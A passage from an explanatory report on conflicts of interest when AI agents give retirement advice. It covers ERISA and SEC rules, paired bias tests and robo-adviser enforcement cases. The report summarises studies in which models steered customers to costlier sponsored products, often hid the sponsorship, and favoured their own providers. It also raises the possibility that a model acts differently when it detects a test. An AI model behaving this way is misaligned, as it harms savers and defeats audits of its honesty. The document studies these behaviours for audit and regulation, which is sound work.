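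The size of these taxes depends on the amount involved. If it were the whole $120,000, the first tax would be $18,000 a year. If it were only the bank's profit, and the bank earned 2% on the deposit, the amount would be $2,400 and the tax $360. A large vendor might regard $360 as a cost of doing business, although the 100% tax would then take more than the remaining profit. The taxes go to the Treasury, so the saver benefits only if the vendor undoes the transaction.

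### An exemption written for human advisers

The Labor Department's broadest exemption for conflicted advice is the one it adopted in December 2020, Prohibited Transaction Exemption 2020-02, or PTE 2020-02. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), a fiduciary that relies on it can accept commissions, payments from third parties and other pay that varies with its advice, including advice to roll over a 401(k). The main conditions are:

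1. The advice is prudent and based on the saver's needs, and does not put the interests of the firm, its affiliates or anyone else ahead of the saver's.
2. The firm's pay is reasonable, it seeks the best execution of trades, and its statements are not materially misleading.
3. Before the transaction, the firm acknowledges in writing that it is a fiduciary and describes its services and material conflicts. Before a rollover, it also gives the saver its specific reasons for recommending one.
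4. The firm's policies reduce conflicts so far that a reasonable person, looking at its incentives as a whole, would see no incentive to put the firm first.
5. The firm reviews its compliance at least once a year, and a senior executive certifies the review.

A firm that breaks a condition can usually keep the exemption if it compensates for any loss, corrects the violation within 90 days of when it learned or should have learned of it, and notifies the department. A firm that violates the conditions intentionally or systematically can lose the exemption for ten years.

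These conditions include disclosure but not the saver's consent. The fourth condition is also much stricter than what the Advisers Act generally requires, because the firm has to change its incentives rather than just describe them.

An agent could draft the reasons for a rollover in seconds, but a fluent explanation would not prove that the agent had based its recommendation on those reasons. According to Groom Law Group, the Florida court that rejected the department's reading of "regular basis" upheld a separate FAQ on the factors a firm should consider and document before recommending a rollover.

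The exemption excludes most AI agents. It does not apply to "robo-advice", defined as advice generated solely by an interactive website from personal information the investor supplies, with no personal interaction with an "Investment Professional". A vendor might argue that its agent falls outside this definition because it reads linked accounts instead of a questionnaire. The agent would still not qualify as an Investment Professional, who must be an individual, a fiduciary and properly licensed. The firm must employ or retain that person, and must be a registered adviser, a bank, an insurer or a registered broker. A developer that is none of these cannot use the exemption.

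It also does not cover a fiduciary who exercises discretion, so it excludes robo-advisers, managed accounts, and any broker-supplied agent that chooses the trades itself.

An agent making a recommendation alone could not qualify for the Labor Department's PTE 2020-02, even if a human adviser with the same conflict could qualify when making the identical recommendation. A vendor could hire licensed advisers to talk to savers about the agent's recommendations, but it would then lose the SEC's exemption for internet-only advisers. It is also unclear how much the human would have to do to qualify for PTE 2020-02. Someone who approved hundreds of the agent's drafts a day might not really be providing advice, and the department no longer endorses the preamble that once explained PTE 2020-02.

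### Consent when an agent acts all day

An agent that makes 40 decisions each trading day makes about 10,000 a year, but it does not necessarily need separate consent for each one. Human managers with discretion don't ask about each trade either, and the *Restatement* accepts consent to transactions "of a specified type" that the client could reasonably expect. For example, a saver could agree once that the agent will sweep spare cash into the affiliated bank.

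An adviser that knowingly sells a client a security from its own account, or buys one from the client for that account, must disclose its role in writing and get the client's consent before completing each transaction. An AI agent that trades between a client's account and its vendor's own account would have to pause for consent before every such trade, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

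Consent given in advance can also become outdated if the developer replaces the model, the vendor signs up a new partner, or the bank cuts its interest rate. The SEC treats the duty to inform clients as continuing, so the vendor would have to work out which changes matter and report them. It could easily send so many notices that savers stopped reading them.

The model's opacity is a more serious difficulty. An engineer can find the line of code that makes a conventional robo-adviser favour an affiliated fund, but a language model has no such line. The vendor knows what it earns if savers choose its bank, but may not know whether, or how much, that interest has affected the agent. The 2019 interpretation focuses on whether a client can understand the "nature, magnitude, and potential effect" of a conflict. The vendor can describe the nature of the conflict and estimate its magnitude from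 its accounts, but it would have to run experiments to find the effect.

A vendor could, for example, test its agent for bias by giving it many savers' cases and varying only which of two otherwise identical banks the vendor owned. If the agent picked the vendor's bank 62% of the time, the vendor could disclose that figure, and savers would learn more about the agent's bias than most human advisers could tell them about their own. A vendor that had never run such a test could still disclose its financial interest, but it would have trouble showing that savers understood what they were accepting. Under the SEC's interpretation, it might then have to remove or reduce the conflict.

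### Whether disclosure is enough

The case for disclosure starts with the Act, which Goldberg described as replacing "caveat emptor" with a philosophy of disclosure. In the economic analysis accompanying the 2019 interpretation, the SEC argued that clients who know about a conflict can watch for it, renegotiate or leave, and that firms may drop a conflict they would rather not disclose. Revenue from a conflict can also keep fees low, so a saver with a small account might sensibly accept a poor rate on cash in return for an agent with no subscription fee. An agent could also improve disclosure by answering a saver's questions about a conflict at any length.

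Supporters of this view argued for it to the SEC while the agency was drafting the interpretation. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SEC Releases Final Interpretation of the Standard of Conduct* reports that the draft referred to "circumstances in which disclosure alone cannot cure a conflict of interest", which worried the industry. The asset manager Allianz told the SEC that it had never encountered a conflict it could not fully disclose. The SEC softened the final text but kept the instruction to eliminate or mitigate conflicts that firms cannot adequately explain.

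Critics of disclosure can cite that same instruction as an acknowledgment that some retail clients will not be able to use what they are told. Knowing that the agent might lean towards its vendor's bank also does not tell a saver how to correct for it, such as whether to hold 20% in cash instead of 30%, or none. A saver who could work that out confidently would have little need for the agent. The vendor also controls how the agent explains the conflict, and has a commercial reason to make the explanation reassuring.

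Disclosure seems adequate for a simple payment attached to one large decision, such as a commission on a rollover, provided the saver sees the amount before deciding. It is much weaker for many small decisions whose combined bias nobody has measured. The ERISA approach is more practical for these decisions because a regulator can check who pays the vendor without interpreting the model.

### The rule the SEC proposed and dropped

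On 26 July 2023 the SEC issued a proposal to move the Advisers Act some way towards that approach. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the proposal was meant to stop brokers and advisers from using predictive analytics, AI and similar technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors.

According to Swan and Appelman (2025), in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, firms would have had to evaluate the conflicts in their use of such technology. Where a conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect. A firm that neutralised the effect could have kept the interest, as long as it stopped that interest from affecting the result. The vendor in the saver's example could have kept its bank only if the bank's profit had no influence on the agent's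 choice, and disclosing the profit would not have been enough.

The securities-law blog Free Writings & Perspectives (2025) called the proposal "extremely controversial". Much of the criticism concerned its breadth. Shustak Reynolds & Partners' *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* quotes a definition of the technology that includes any "analytical, technological, or computational function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method". It could cover a retirement calculator or a spreadsheet as well as a language model. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" on the use of technology. The proposal also departed, for software only, from the usual rule that clients can consent to a conflict once they understand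 it. A human adviser with the same incentive would have stayed under the usual rule.

Both sides of this dispute can cite the opacity of models. A firm that could not tell whether its model took the firm's interest into account would have struggled to complete the required evaluation, and might have given up a useful product. But if a firm with access to the model cannot detect a bias, a saver reading a disclosure is even less likely to detect it.

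The SEC announced on 12 June 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal along with 13 others. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the withdrawal notice, stated that the agency did not intend to issue final rules on any of them.

A year later, the House Democrats who wrote to Atkins about AI agents urged him to revisit the issues the proposal had raised. In the letter, released by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, they warned that training data may favour certain issuers or investment products, and that a model's output can be "difficult to reproduce, and difficult to audit". If the SEC responded with a new rule, it would have to publish a proposal and invite public comment again.

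## How a vendor's incentives reach an agent's recommendations

An AI agent earns nothing from its advice, but its vendor may earn more from one recommendation than from another. The vendor also decides which products the agent can consider, writes its instructions and chooses which version to release. Revenue can influence any of these decisions, so an agent may favour the vendor even if nobody told it to.

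### What the cash costs the saver

Suppose the vendor's affiliated bank pays 2 percentage points less on the saver's $120,000 than a money market fund (a low-risk fund that holds short-term debt) would. If the bank can earn the fund's yield on the deposit, the vendor's group makes $2,400 a year.

The saver's cost depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If the saver needed $120,000 in cash anyway, the cost is the same $2,400. If the money would otherwise have been in shares and bonds expected to earn 4 percentage points more than the bank pays, the expected cost is $4,800 a year, or 1.2% of the whole account. A vendor that openly charged 0.25% of the account would collect $1,000. Even if it openly charged $2,400, as much as it makes on the cash, the saver would be $2,400 a year better off on average with the money invested.

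The general formula is:

Saver's expected yearly cost = N × (m − b) + (C − N) × (a − b)

C is the cash held at the affiliated bank, and N is the part of it that the saver needed in cash anyway. The bank pays b, the money market fund yields m, and the assets that the cash displaced have an expected return of a, all after fees. The vendor gains C × (m − b). If the saver needed $40,000 of $120,000 in cash, the cost to the saver would be $800 on that part and $3,200 on the other $80,000, or $4,000 in total.

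The formula covers one year, leaves out compounding, and sets the bank's costs at zero. The comparison with the 0.25% fee leaves out any other income the vendor charging it may earn from the account. The formula also counts the whole extra return on shares and bonds as a loss to the saver, which is debatable. Those assets earn more on average partly because they can fall in value, and a 58-year-old may have good reasons to hold less of them. Someone who sees the extra return as fair payment for risk would put the cost at $2,400. The bank deposit also has federal insurance, which a money market fund lacks.

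### Decisions before the saver asks anything

An agent can only recommend products it can find. If the vendor's bank is the only place for cash on the agent's menu, even an unbiased agent would send the $120,000 there. This problem is older than language models. According to Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has recommended that firms identify and mitigate conflicts from including their own products in automated portfolios.

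The vendor can also set the share of cash in advance, as Schwab and Ally did in robo-adviser accounts for which the SEC later penalized them. An agent might take a 30% cash allocation from a template and give the saver sensible reasons for it, such as stability near retirement, even though the vendor chose the figure to earn revenue.

The agent's objective is harder to inspect. Developers tune a model to score well on some measure, and deployers often compare several versions of a product and keep the one that performs best. A deployer that judges performance by deposits or completed rollovers will tend to keep a version that steers savers towards its own bank. It could do this without intending to, and the instructions for that version might not mention the bank.

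Training can have a similar effect. A model's training data contains far more text about large fund companies than small ones, and the people who rate its answers may prefer names they recognise. If a vendor trains the model on customers' conversations and treats each newly opened account as a success, the model will learn to persuade customers to open accounts.

### Influence during the conversation

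A vendor's incentives reach an agent's recommendations most directly through the system prompt, the instructions that a deployer places before each conversation and that users normally don't see. The instruction that creates the bias can be very short. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) tilted portfolios with lines such as "Strongly prefer VGT" (a technology fund), then applied limits on fees, volatility and concentration. Such limits can catch a portfolio concentrated in one fund, but they would not catch a switch between two similar banks.

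An agent also relies on search results and tools that other companies supply. A partner's tool might return a list of IRA providers ranked by what they pay. Some tools already carry advertising, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that deliver ads to agents through MCP, the standard Robinhood uses to connect outside agents. In *The Illusion of Choice*, poisoned sources combined with instructions to reframe the evidence cut decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. The experiment doesn't show how much damage bad search results would do alone.

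An advertisement can appear next to an answer without changing it. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft say that sponsored content should stay separate from their assistants' answers and should not influence them. A referral fee is more troubling because the vendor collects it only if the saver follows the recommendation.

Trading firms pay some brokers to send them customers' orders, a practice called payment for order flow, and typically pay more for options than for shares. A broker that supplies its own agent would therefore earn more if the agent traded often or favoured options than if it bought a few funds and held them.

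Finally, the vendor can use what it knows about the saver. Linked accounts could show when a large sum is about to become available, and an agent could time its suggestion to that moment. The questions an agent asks also influence the outcome, an effect that *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studied with simulated shoppers. An agent that never asks a saver what the old plan charges could make a rollover look better than it is.

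### Who holds the evidence

| Route | Who can see it | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of products | The deployer; the saver only if shown the full list | The list, the rules for joining it and the contracts behind it |
| Default share of cash | The deployer; the saver sees the figure but not the reason | Internal papers and revenue forecasts from when the firm set it |
| Objective | Whoever tunes the agent or chooses between versions | The scoring rule and the results that decided each release |
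| Training data and feedback | The developer, and only in part | Data sources and instructions to raters; often no single record |
| Deployer's instructions | The deployer, and usually the developer if it runs the model | Dated copies of every system prompt |
| Search and partners' tools | The deployer and the partner | Logs of the raw results, and contracts on ranking |
| Advertising and referral fees | The vendor and whoever pays it | Contracts, and payments matched to conversations |
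| Payment for order flow | The broker and the trading firm; the public in aggregate | Order-routing reports, and trading volume with and without the agent |
| Use of the saver's data | The deployer and anyone it shares data with | Logs of which account details reached the model |

The saver can see very little of this. With an outside agent, the developer has the record of the conversation and the broker has the record of the orders. An investigator would need both records to show that a payment led to a trade.

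### Experiments with a sponsor in the instructions

Several experiments in 2026 tested what models do when their instructions mention a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. The model then recommended either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one that cost roughly half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsors at random for each trial.

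Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models recommended it to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Letting the models reason before answering made them more likely to recommend it to well-off customers.

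In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular non-sponsored flight. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they concealed the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. They did not misstate facts such as prices or flight times, so a check for false statements would not have caught the concealment.

Telling a model to act only for the customer helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. So a vendor can't assume that a line about the client's best interest will cancel out a sponsorship elsewhere in the prompt.

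*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points.

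In the SEC's view, a client should understand a conflict's magnitude and potential effect. If this result holds for financial agents, the size of a payment may be a poor guide to how strongly it affects the advice, and a vendor that halved its commission might not halve the bias.

Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, the sponsored rate fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. This works well for flights, where the choice depends mostly on price, but no equally simple instruction exists for choosing a retirement portfolio.

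The test closest to finance involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. Wu and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders to a customer in financial trouble if this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of trials, while every other model tested did so in at least 60%.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the flight study shows only that "LLMs follow instructions", not that any live product steers its users. The post is right about live products, since the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. But the prompts left the decision to the model, and the models made very different decisions. The objection also matters less for a fiduciary, because a vendor that writes such an instruction is responsible for it regardless of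 how closely the model follows it.

### Preferences without a sponsor

A model may also favour its own developer's products without being asked to. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this in programming, where a model often has to choose between services such as Google's and Amazon's cloud platforms. The researchers gave 20 kinds of task to ten models with ties to a service provider and three without. For each affiliated model, they measured how often it chose its own provider's services and subtracted how often the unaffiliated models chose the same services.

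Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents and wrote whole sets of files, the bias reached 39.2 points. In the strongest case, an agent that began with its own provider's service used that provider again in 90.3% of later files, although those files had no technical need for it. An agent that opened an account at its vendor's bank might likewise keep using that bank, but nobody has shown that bias in programming tasks carries over to financial ones. The bias may also come from better training on the provider's documentation rather than from favoritism, but the customer would still get a biased recommendation.

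Some models also describe their makers more favourably. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own company's controversies than other models were. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta and Google. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means total partiality. A user would be unlikely to notice an effect of that size in conversation, but it could matter if a saver asked an agent whether its vendor's bank had a good record.

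Models also favour familiar names when they recommend investments. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent 16,200 prompts to seven models, five times each, for a total of 567,000 samples. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product it names equally and approaches 1 if its recommendations go almost entirely to a few products. The average was about 0.93. Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models, and prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

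An excellent adviser might recommend the same cheap index fund to nearly everyone, so concentrated recommendations are not necessarily bad advice. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers there found that models often named Vanguard or Fidelity index funds even when users had not asked for specific products. One of the researchers, de Silva, considered these recommendations reasonable but warned that developers may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products. Even if a model's preference for certain funds costs savers nothing today, its developer could profit from that preference if a fund company offered to pay for it.

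These built-in preferences can also work against the vendor. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) warns that a firm may want to target energy companies while its model keeps favouring technology companies. The vendor then has a problem with its duty of care, but not with its duty of loyalty unless it profits from the model's preference.

### How people respond to slanted advice

Biased advice does little harm if people ignore it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether people ignore such advice in an online experiment with 3,700 participants. Each investor decided how much to put into an index fund and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged more for each purchase and the other charged more at the end. For any given contribution, one of the two was better however the market moved, even though the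 choice looked like a trade-off.

The researchers randomly chose one of two providers and told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote it. In a separate check without that instruction, the model had identified the better provider 99% of the time.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
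| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Self-described financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore helped investors a great deal when its incentives matched their interests, and harmed them slightly more than that when the two conflicted. Financial knowledge gave limited protection. Investors who contributed larger amounts tended to be more financially literate, and 88% of them chose the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund.

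In an experiment described in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), investors using a bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice. Knowing this did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence, and Herweg concludes that transparency about the use of AI is not enough. The experiment is good evidence against vague disclosure but weaker evidence against the more specific disclosure the SEC expects from an adviser, because investors did not know how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. A saver who read "we earn $2,400 a year if you choose this bank" might react differently.

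Chatbots can slant advice without lying. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told chatbots to sell sponsored books. The chatbots praised those books and added caveats about the others, but they rarely fabricated anything outright. Without the instruction to persuade, they described sponsored and ordinary books in almost the same way, which suggests that a sponsorship label alone may have little effect.

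### From flights to retirement accounts

The shopping experiments are better evidence that steering can happen than of how often it would happen in retirement advice. A traveller can easily see that a sponsored flight costs twice as much, but a saver has to know the other rate to notice that an affiliated bank pays 2 percentage points less, and the loss builds up gradually over years. A saver may also make only one rollover, so unlike a traveller, they may have no chance to use what they learn from a bad choice.

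The effect of wealth may not carry over either. A model might reasonably infer that a rich traveller minds a $700 ticket less because it is a small part of their wealth. That inference would be a mistake in investing, because a low rate on cash costs rich and poor savers the same percentage. If a model made that mistake, a saver with $400,000 would be at more risk than one with $4,000.

Other differences could make financial agents safer. Models are trained on a lot of advice in favour of cheap index funds, which may make them less likely to recommend expensive funds. A registered adviser also has legal reasons to keep sponsors out of its prompts. The fund experiment shows that people follow slanted financial advice, but because the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote a provider, it doesn't show how often an agent would favour an affiliated bank after a mild hint or no hint.

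### Running the same saver twice

Swapping which bank the vendor owns is one kind of paired test, in which a vendor or auditor runs the same saver with and without the incentive. For the $400,000 saver, a fuller version might work like this:

1. Fix the saver's age, balances, goals and answers, along with the menu, the market data and the version of the model.
2. Run the agent with its real instructions and tools. Then remove the sponsor or swap the affiliated bank, and run it again.
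3. Repeat both runs many times with the banks in random order, because a model can give different answers to the same question.
4. Record the share of runs that choose the affiliate, the dollars in cash, whether the agent recommends a rollover, and whether it discloses the conflict.
5. Do the same for many different savers.

The analysis should focus on the pairs in which the recommendation changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 savers, the agent recommends the affiliated bank to 70 only when the incentive is present and to 30 only when it is absent. The other 900 get the same result both times. If the incentive had no effect, the 100 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The net effect is 40 savers, or 4 percentage points, which no saver could detect from their own conversation. If each of the 40 is worth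 $2,400 a year to the vendor, the incentive brings in an average of $96 a year per saver, or $9.6 million a year across 100,000 similar savers.

Maier and colleagues used this method, McNemar's test, to compare replies with and without the request for a neutral table. In 465 of 1,000 pairs, only the reply without the request included the sponsored flight. In 6 pairs, only the reply with the request included it.

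The saver's answers have to stay fixed because small changes in them can hide the effect. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) used answers that the same people gave to a risk-tolerance question six months apart. The change in that one rating moved the models' advice by 11.2 to 17.7 points, far more than the 4-point effect in the example. Telling the models to act in the client's best interest barely changed this swing.

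The measured rate also depends on how replies are scored. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same replies, and the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. In an early version of their pipeline, a limit on the length of the classifier's output had produced a rate of just 4.7%. A vendor could make the same mistake and report in good faith that its agent rarely favored sponsored products. It is safer to have the agent return its recommendation as product names and dollar amounts, which ordinary software can count.

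Auditors also need a strict definition of a recommendation. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests whether agents endorse products promoted on manipulated web pages, and it counts an endorsement even if the agent adds a generic disclaimer such as "consult a financial advisor". An audit of retirement advice should do the same, since the saver may act on the recommendation and ignore the disclaimer.

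### What a paired test misses

A paired test detects only the incentives that the tester switches off. If the vendor's bank is the only one on the menu in both runs, removing the sponsor from the prompt will change nothing, and the agent will pass. The tester would have to add rival banks to the menu. The test would also miss a default of 30% in cash unless the tester varied it.

Preferences from training are harder to remove because they are part of the model. Changing which bank the prompt names as the affiliate won't help much if the model already associates one bank's name with its developer. The tester can invent names for the banks, or follow Catal and colleagues and compare the agent with models from unaffiliated developers. But invented names also keep the agent from using legitimate knowledge about real banks, and unaffiliated models may share the same preference for familiar companies.

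Fixing the saver's answers also hides any steering through the agent's choice of questions. If the test supplies the old plan's charges at the start, it can't show whether the agent would have asked about them. A second version could use a simulated saver who reveals each fact only when asked, although *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cautions that simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for people in general.

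Outsiders such as savers and journalists can vary the question but can't remove the vendor's system prompt or disconnect its partners, so the most informative comparison requires the vendor's cooperation or a regulator's order. The result also applies only to the version tested, and a new model or partner could change it. A model might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested, so auditors should also compare the test results with real recommendations.

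Even a perfect result on a conflict test would show only that the incentive did not change the agent's recommendations. The agent could recommend the same unsuitable portfolio with and without a sponsor, so testing for conflicts cannot replace testing for suitability.

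## What regulators have punished in automated and retirement advice

In most cases against automated advisers, the SEC compared what a firm told its clients with what its software did or what its internal documents showed, and charged the firm when they didn't match. Regulators have so far caught these advisers without running paired tests.

The firms that settled neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and the findings don't bind anyone else. No court tested them, so they are better evidence of what the SEC is willing to charge than of what the law requires. Most of the charges rest on section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, which bans practices that operate as a fraud or deceit on a client. A vendor could violate it by describing its agent carelessly, even without meaning to mislead anyone, because negligence is enough.

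### Cash that earned money for the adviser

The largest settlement with a robo-adviser concerned cash held in clients' portfolios. Schwab advertised its Intelligent Portfolios service as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees, and kept part of each portfolio in cash. From March 2015 to November 2018, it told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's data showed that under most market conditions clients would earn less for the same risk because of the cash. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

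In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, made up of about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. The SEC charged two of the subsidiaries under section 206(2), the third with misleading advertising, and all three with inadequate compliance policies. The settlement also required an independent consultant to review the firm's disclosures and marketing. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said in the agency's announcement that the level of cash was really decided "by how much money the company wanted to make".

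The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) concerns similar conduct on a smaller scale. Ally Invest offered robo-adviser accounts that charged no advisory fee and held 30% in cash, and for three years these were the default for new robo-adviser clients. An outside broker held the cash and deposited it at various banks, including Ally's own bank, which earned money by lending it out. The outside broker also passed part of its interest to Ally's affiliated broker.

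Ally told clients that the cash was a buffer against risk, but not that it had chosen 30% partly to make up for the fee it did not charge. It also told them that it managed their portfolios according to Modern Portfolio Theory, a method for finding the mix of investments with the highest expected return for a given risk, but it had applied the method only to the other 70%. On 23 March 2026 Ally agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty for violating section 206(2) and to send the SEC's order to every affected client. As Stradley Ronon points out, the SEC made no finding that clients lost money and did not order Ally to repay anyone.

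The penalty may well have been smaller than the income from the arrangement. The SEC did not publish what the group earned on the cash, but Ally managed $1.389 billion for about 80,000 clients in August 2025. If half of that money was in accounts with 30% cash, and the group earned 1% a year on that cash, its income would have been about $2.1 million a year.

Ally's clients held 30% in cash, the same share the agent proposes for the saver with $400,000. The SEC did not find that 30% was too much, and the settlement did not require Ally to reduce it. The SEC treated the violation as ending in August 2025, when Ally added a disclosure about the conflict.

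The SEC is still bringing cases about clients' cash. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes a settlement with Snowden Capital Advisors, which manages about $8.9 billion. Snowden's affiliated broker earned money from clients' cash and from marked-up interest on their loans. In some instances Snowden told clients about the payments but did not properly explain the conflict they created. The SEC also objected to contract terms that appeared to limit Snowden's liability. Snowden agreed to pay about $365,000.

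### Promises the software did not keep

Two cases concern tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce the client's tax bill. It has no use inside an IRA or 401(k), where gains and losses are not taxed year by year, but a retirement account can interfere with it. If the client buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days of the sale, the sale becomes a "wash sale" and the client cannot use the loss that year. The tax authorities also apply this rule to purchases in the client's IRA, so an agent that sees only one of a saver's accounts could unknowingly undo the benefit.

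Wealthfront told clients from October 2012 to May 2016 that it monitored all their accounts to avoid trades that might trigger a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the firm had not programmed its software to do this. Rebalancing a portfolio or following a client's instruction could cause a wash sale, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in the programme. Wealthfront had also paid bloggers about $97,000 to refer clients without the required disclosures. It paid a $250,000 penalty and sent the order to its clients.

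The harm to Wealthfront's clients was small. Wealthfront said that wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses it harvested from 2014 to 2016, which lowered the average client's annual harvesting yield from 5.8% to 5.67% (InvestmentNews, *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*, 2018). The SEC used the same 2.3% figure in its order. It still charged Wealthfront, because the company's disclosure to clients was false and they harvested slightly fewer losses as a result.

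Betterment, another robo-adviser, settled SEC charges over its own tax-loss harvesting service in April 2023. The SEC found that between 2016 and 2019 the firm had switched its software from scanning some accounts every day to scanning them every other day, without telling the clients. It had also failed to disclose a limit in the program that affected certain clients, and two coding errors had stopped the software from harvesting some losses. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty for distribution to affected clients.

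### False claims about returns and about AI

Hedgeable was a small robo-adviser that had registered as an internet adviser in 2009. On its website, it compared its clients' returns over 2014 and 2015 with a "Robo-Index" of two competitors. It reported that its clients gained 4.2% a year while the index lost 0.53% a year.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) describes several faults in the firm's comparison of its clients' returns with those of its competitors. Hedgeable counted only accounts that had stayed open and invested for a full calendar year, 22 in 2014 and 38 in 2015, and left out 1,104 others. Clients with poor returns were probably more likely to leave, so this made the firm's returns look better. Hedgeable had no access to its competitors' results, so it estimated them from what their websites showed when it went through the steps to open an account. It presented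 both its own returns and its competitors' as yearly rates, although the figures were totals for the two years.

Hedgeable's compliance officer did not know that the firm's social media posts counted as marketing and so had not reviewed them. The firm, which was already closing its advisory business, paid $80,000. Its case and Wealthfront's, both announced on 21 December 2018, were the SEC's first enforcement actions against robo-advisers. The SEC (2021) later charged Emperor Investments, a Canadian robo-adviser, with misleading US investors about its performance and using paid bloggers without adequate disclosure.

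In March 2024 the SEC settled its first two cases against advisers for false claims about AI. Delphia had claimed since 2019 that its AI used data shared by clients to choose investments, but it had never built an algorithm that did so. It admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim in some of its marketing. It paid $225,000. Global Predictions paid $175,000 because it could not support its claims to be the first regulated AI financial adviser and to offer "expert AI-driven forecasts".

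The SEC made a similar allegation about automation in an October 2026 lawsuit. According to Morrison Foerster, the SEC accuses two former executives of Linqto, a platform for investing in private companies, of promoting "dynamic pricing" while staff set the prices by hand. The SEC says one of the executives kept substantial control over prices even after an algorithm was running. No court has ruled on these allegations, and most of the lawsuit concerns other conduct.

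### Faults inside the model

The two largest settlements over faulty models involved firms that mostly served institutions and wealthy investors. AXA Rosenberg managed money with a quantitative model, and a coding error introduced in 2007 disabled one of the model's main risk controls. A senior official learned of the error in June 2009 and told colleagues to keep quiet about it. The firm corrected the code later that year but did not tell clients until April 2010, and in the meantime it blamed poor results on the market.

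In February 2011 the firm agreed to pay clients $217 million for their losses, plus a $25 million penalty. The SEC charged it with misleading clients and lacking adequate procedures to ensure the model worked as intended. Concealing the coding error made the case much worse, as the SEC did not treat every such error as fraud.

Two Sigma, which also trades by algorithm, settled in January 2025. By March 2019, its employees knew that many staff could change stored values used by its live trading models, but the firm did not address this until August 2023. By then, one employee had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, causing trades the firm would not otherwise have made. Some clients gained, while others did about $165 million worse. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid the $165 million and paid $90 million in penalties.

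The SEC charged Two Sigma with breaching its fiduciary duties by failing to address a known weakness. An agent has similar weak points, and a deployer might let many more people edit its system prompt than edit trading code.

### Human advisers paid to enrol savers

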